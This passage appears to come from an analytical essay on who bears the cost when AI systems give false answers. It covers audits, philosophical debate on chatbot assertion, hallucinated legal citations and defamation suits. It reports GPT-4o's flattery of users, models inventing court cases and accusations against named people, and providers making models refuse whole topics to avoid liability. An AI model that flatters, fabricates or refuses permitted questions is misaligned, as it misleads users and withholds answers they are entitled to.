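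Providers could also restrict new versions at first, releasing them only to a few volunteers or for low-risk tasks. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an opt-in early testing phase. But its earlier trial users had liked the flattering model, so a trial helps only if somebody looks for the right faults. A trial also keeps everyone else on the older and perhaps worse model for longer.

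Public records of incidents would preserve failures that users forget. Longoni and colleagues cite a database showing that the press reported more than 370 incidents involving AI and algorithms in three years, 140 of them in government. A list like this can show what kinds of failure occur, but not how often, because it doesn't count the times a system worked. It also depends on somebody noticing a failure and telling a journalist. Marchal and colleagues propose that providers publicly log important updates and withdraw outputs that are demonstrably false. But withdrawing an answer that only one person saw would do little good unless the provider also told that person.

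Independent audits could find faults that nobody has reported. Bailey calls for auditors to publish error rates and how quickly providers correct mistakes. Marchal and colleagues want the public to help decide how much error is acceptable before a system may work on its own in fields such as medicine or law. Such checks resemble the certificates that let patients trust a doctor they can't judge, but an AI model, unlike a doctor, can be replaced by a different version soon after it is certified. An auditor who certified GPT-4o would have had to repeat the work for each of its five updates to keep the certificate current.

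Audits also find only what the auditors test for, which is why OpenAI missed its model's flattery. Users noticed it within days. The best record would therefore combine regular tests with user complaints and link both to an exact version of the model. Few patients would read it, but a hospital choosing an assistant for thousands of them would have much more reason to, and could drop a model with a bad record on behalf of them all.

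## Who pays when an AI says something false?

When a hospital drops an unreliable model, the provider loses a customer, but the model itself has no money to lose and shows little sign of caring when people stop believing it. The losses from its false answers therefore fall on others, usually the people who believed them. Courts sometimes shift those losses to a user who repeated the answer, a business that deployed the model, or the provider.

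### Can a speaker with nothing to lose assert anything?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can make assertions only if its output has the function of describing the world and those it deals with can sanction it. On their view, a model that has learned only the statistical patterns of text fails the first requirement. A model that its provider has refined to give correct answers may meet the first but still fails the second, so neither kind of model makes assertions.

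Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* that, on this view, sanctioning requires hearers to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker to be sensitive to this, and the loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. People can keep track of how often a chatbot is right, and training can make a model sensitive to their judgments. Butlin and Viebahn think current chatbots fail only the last condition.

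Butlin and Viebahn illustrate this with an imaginary thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism, but it would be odd to call the complaints sanctions, because they do it no harm. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system can have interests only if it is conscious or cares about something, and they saw little reason to think chatbots met either condition. They were writing about the models of early 2024, and a later system could in principle be different.

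The computational linguist David Schlangen (2025) made a similar point on a lecture slide, where he said that a commitment isn't a commitment if breaking it can't have consequences.

Williams and Bayne reply that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who says "zoo!" when asked what she did today may only partly understand the word, and she has no reputation to protect, but she is doing something close to what her older brother does when he says he went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne call her a proto-asserter and think chatbots are too. Chatbots defend, explain and withdraw their claims much as people do. People also complain that a model "hallucinates" when it gets a date wrong but not when it makes up a story on request, so they already treat some of its output as claims of fact.

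The comparison between chatbots and toddlers works better for understanding than for sanctions. A toddler will soon care whether people believe her, and until then her parents can take responsibility for what she says. Nobody expects a chatbot to develop this concern, so it matters more who takes responsibility for what it says.

One proposal is that the AI system's owner is responsible for what it says. In an example from the philosopher Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for the request. Similarly, if a police department lets an AI system issue traffic fines, the department is arguably speaking through it. Williams and Bayne object that nobody plays the father's role for an ordinary chatbot, because no person decided on the sentence it wrote. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* adds that speakers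 owe their commitments to the particular person they address, and questions whether an owner can take over those commitments.

The objection is much weaker when a company uses a chatbot to deal with its own customers. An airline's chatbot makes statements on the airline's behalf, as the traffic system does for the police. A general-purpose model that answers a question about a rash isn't clearly doing so on anyone's behalf.

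### Do people want to punish AI?

Most people seem less strict than these philosophers. In an experiment Markus Kneer published in 2021, participants were about as willing to say that a robot had lied, and to blame it, as they were with a person. They may mean this literally. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes another study, by Stuart and Kneer, in which participants agreed that a robot really knew its action would cause harm and denied that this was a figure of speech. But it also cites several other studies in which people blamed humans more than machines for the same act.

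Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 Americans about harm in medicine or war. Each participant read about harm caused by an AI program, a robot or a person. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 3:

| | AI program or robot | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserves punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
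| Aware of its actions | 0.54 | 1.92 |

So participants wanted some punishment for machines that they considered barely aware of what they were doing. On average, they doubted that punishment would deter the machine from future offences (−0.75 on a scale from −2 to 2) or serve as retribution (−0.89). They were more hopeful that the machine would learn from it (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), although a machine with no assets can't pay compensation.

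The results held up in a smaller, demographically representative sample of 244 people. But the scenarios were about physical harm, and people may react less strongly to a false statement.

People may also punish on impulse. Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program split a shared fund unfairly. Some participants gave up part of their reward to reduce the computer's, then recognized that money meant nothing to it.

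In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap". When someone suffers harm, people look for a culprit who deserves to suffer in return. If an AI system caused the harm, it isn't a suitable target, because it isn't culpable in the way a person can be. Its developers may not be suitable either if they neither intended nor foresaw what happened. Philosophers had already described a "responsibility gap", the problem of deciding who should answer for what an autonomous system does. Danaher's gap can remain even after a company has accepted responsibility and compensated the victim, because payment may not satisfy the wish to see a wrongdoer punished.

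Punishing the developer instead may not satisfy people's desire for retribution either. Ungless and colleagues cite the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who points out that victims can't choose to get satisfaction from punishing a different target. Deleting the system might not help, since people don't see being switched off as inherently harmful to a machine. Lima and colleagues mention two replies to Danaher. Kraaijeveld argues that people can control their desire for retribution, and Sætra argues that a conflict between public intuition and the law is dangerous only if it destabilizes the law.

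The gap probably matters less for false answers than for deaths. A traveller who booked the wrong ticket on a chatbot's advice mostly wants his money back. A penalty also has to reach someone who can change the model's answers if it is to discourage more false ones, even if the victim is angrier with the machine. The bigger danger is that people who are content to blame the machine may fail to hold its owner responsible. Ungless and colleagues use the term "agency laundering" for companies' attempts to distance themselves from outcomes they are responsible for.

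### Users who pass false answers on

A model has nothing to lose when its answer is false, but someone who repeats that answer under her own name does. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that people should stake some of their reputation on what they publicly assert. Lawyers risk more than most people because judges can fine them for what they file.

In 2023, a judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) that he had been naive to hope the publicity would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded an estimated 712 court decisions about hallucinated material, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating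 Overworked Judges* (2025)). Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem persisted despite court orders on the use of AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's count had reached 2,334 by late November 2026. A barrister's separate list for Britain had 76 confirmed or suspected cases by early September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*). Neither list can include fake citations that nobody noticed.

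Most of the people in these cases were representing themselves. The legal AI vendor Vaquill counted 885 American entries for them in Charlotin's data and 587 for lawyers. It put the median penalty at $3,000 and the largest American penalty involving a lawyer at about $110,000. In June 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 after both sides in the same case cited decisions that didn't exist (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026)).

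Judges also consider how lawyers behave once someone has found the mistake. In a Delaware case, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). In New York, a lawyer lost his case because of false citations and then had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. The judge noted that the lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Courts partly draw the distinction Morin wanted between honest mistakes and dishonesty, but like Mercier they penalize carelessness too.

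The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, though the latest figures may rise as Charlotin finds more cases. Meanwhile, lawyers appear to be using AI more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. So invented citations have probably become rarer relative to how much lawyers use AI.

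Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools for the decline, not the fines. A rough calculation suggests why fines might have a limited effect. Suppose that a lawyer files a brief written by AI without checking it, that there is a 5% chance it contains an invented case, and that someone notices half of such cases. With a fine of $3,000, her expected loss is

0.05 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $75

Many lawyers charge more than that for the hour it might take to check the brief. If a better model reduces the chance of an invented case to 1%, the expected fine falls to $15. Better models therefore produce fewer false citations, but they also give lawyers less reason to look for the ones that remain. A lawyer can lose much more than the fine, though. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing his clients in an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in legal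 costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).

Fines on users put little direct pressure on providers. Charlotin's data don't identify the AI tool in most of the American cases involving lawyers, so lawyers can't use them to learn which tool invents the most court decisions. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. Hicks warns that AI can produce arguments that subtly hurt the client, and an opposing lawyer has little reason to point those out.

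Outside the courts, people can lose standing just for using AI, whether or not it was wrong. Sarkar (2025), in *AI Could Have Written This*, uses the term "AI shaming" for judging people negatively because they used AI. Examples include comparing someone's work to AI output as an insult, or trying to damage someone's reputation by accusing them of using AI. This is a poor way to encourage accuracy, because a writer who admits to using AI and checks every claim may lose as much standing as one who checks nothing. It also gives both writers a reason to hide their use of AI, although readers would benefit from knowing where the claims came from.

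### Businesses and providers in court

The best-known ruling against a business over its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved relatives, and he relied on it. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada as responsible for the accuracy of its chatbot as for the rest of its website. Ungless and colleagues regard the airline's defence as an attempt at agency laundering. The ruling fits the idea that a company speaks through its chatbot, and it puts the cost on a party that can do something about the problem. An airline may not be able to retrain a model, but it can change suppliers or have the chatbot send customers to the page with the rules.

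Providers of general-purpose models have been harder to hold responsible. In 2023, a journalist repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun rights organization. Its output included the false claim that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the organization's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds, which Tedone (2026) sets out.

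First, the judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the answer as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it could be inaccurate, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). The judge also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. As a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice", which in American law means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Finally, he had suffered no damage, as he admitted. Georgia law also barred him from getting punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction (Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025)).

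The actual malice requirement suits publishers who know what they are publishing. An AI provider usually doesn't know what its model has generated for a particular user, which protects it from liability, at least until somebody complains.

James Keene's complaint to Google is central to his lawsuit against the company. Keene, who says he is a former FBI operative and whose story became a television series, alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI summaries described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that, according to Keene, he complained within days and Google apologized privately. But he says a summary repeated the claim about a life sentence in June 2026, and another called him a former drug kingpin in September. If he can prove this, Google would struggle to argue that it didn't know there was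 a problem. It might still argue that correcting one sentence doesn't stop a model from producing a different falsehood about the same man. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint in October, but his claims remain unproven.

The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over its earlier chatbot, Bard, which he says invented accusations of sexual assault against him. In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (*Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, Claims Journal, 2026). Starbuck claims Google deliberately built a bias against him into the system, and says he learned this from the chatbot. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this as a new way to try to prove actual malice. The judge called the theory "sensational" but thought it was too early to rule out that an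 AI could examine its own programming.

The chatbot's output is poor evidence, however, because a model can generate false claims about its maker's motives as easily as about Starbuck. Internal documents or the engineers' testimony would be much better.

A suit that survives a motion to dismiss can still fail. Walters's did so in January 2024 (Brown and Hummel (2024), in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*), but he lost 16 months later. Starbuck also sued Meta over its chatbot but dropped that case. A German court has gone further than the American ones by ruling that Google is liable for false claims in its AI summaries. Google was challenging the decision in June 2026 (MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026)).

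Defamation law protects people whose reputations are damaged by a falsehood, so a patient who takes bad advice about a rash can't use it. Regulators' fines don't cover such cases either. The European Union's AI Act allows large fines for conduct such as banned forms of manipulation or failing to meet documentation duties, but it doesn't make a false answer an offence in itself.

### When does liability make a model more truthful?

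A provider that has to pay for false answers may improve its model's accuracy, but it may instead add a disclaimer or have the model refuse to answer. Its choice depends on how much the answers earn, how much improvement would cost and how much protection a disclaimer gives.

Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers on some topic and 50 are false. One false answer in five leads to a successful claim costing the provider 100, so the expected liability is

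50 × 0.2 × 100 = 1,000

For 300, the provider could halve the number of false answers, and with it the liability. The table shows what it would have left after these costs in three situations:

| The provider's choice | Answers earn 1,500; disclaimers give no protection | Answers earn 600; disclaimers give no protection | Answers earn 1,500; a disclaimer cuts liability by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model as it is | 500 | −400 | **1,400** |
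| Halve the false answers | **700** | −200 | 1,150 |
| Refuse to answer | **0** | **0** | 0 |

In the first situation, liability works as intended. The provider does best by improving the model, and refusing to answer would earn it nothing. In the second, it does best by refusing, although 950 of the 1,000 answers would have been correct. In the third, it adds a disclaimer without fixing the false answers. Improving the model would be worthwhile there only if a disclaimer cut liability by less than 40%.

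How courts treat disclaimers therefore matters a great deal. In the Walters case, warnings helped OpenAI win. Google has also pointed to a notice that its AI "may include mistakes", though Google and Keene disagree about whether the notice appeared with the statements about him.

A notice that appears under every answer can't help the reader tell the true answers from the false ones. If courts accept such notices as a defence, the user bears the losses from false answers instead of the provider, and the answers become no more reliable.

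The journalist in the Walters case had better warnings than that, because ChatGPT gave them during the conversation. Warnings are more useful if they appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. Courts could encourage this by counting specific warnings, but not general ones, in a provider's favor. A provider might then make its model express doubt about everything, but users would find the model less helpful and might switch to a competitor.

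Refusals also vary in usefulness. A model that declines only the questions it would have got wrong spares users false answers and still gives them true ones. Refusing a whole topic withholds the true answers too, and may also annoy people. In the conversations Biswas and Lin analysed, when users were looking for information, refusals were more closely associated with objections than with requests for evidence.

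Liability also does little to reduce falsehoods that nobody discovers or can sue over. If only one false answer in 200 led to a successful claim in the example, the expected liability would be 25, and a provider would not pay 300 to halve it. The people best placed to sue are those named in false answers and customers misled by a company's chatbot about the company's terms. A provider could therefore reduce its legal costs by stopping its model from discussing named people, without improving its advice about rashes.
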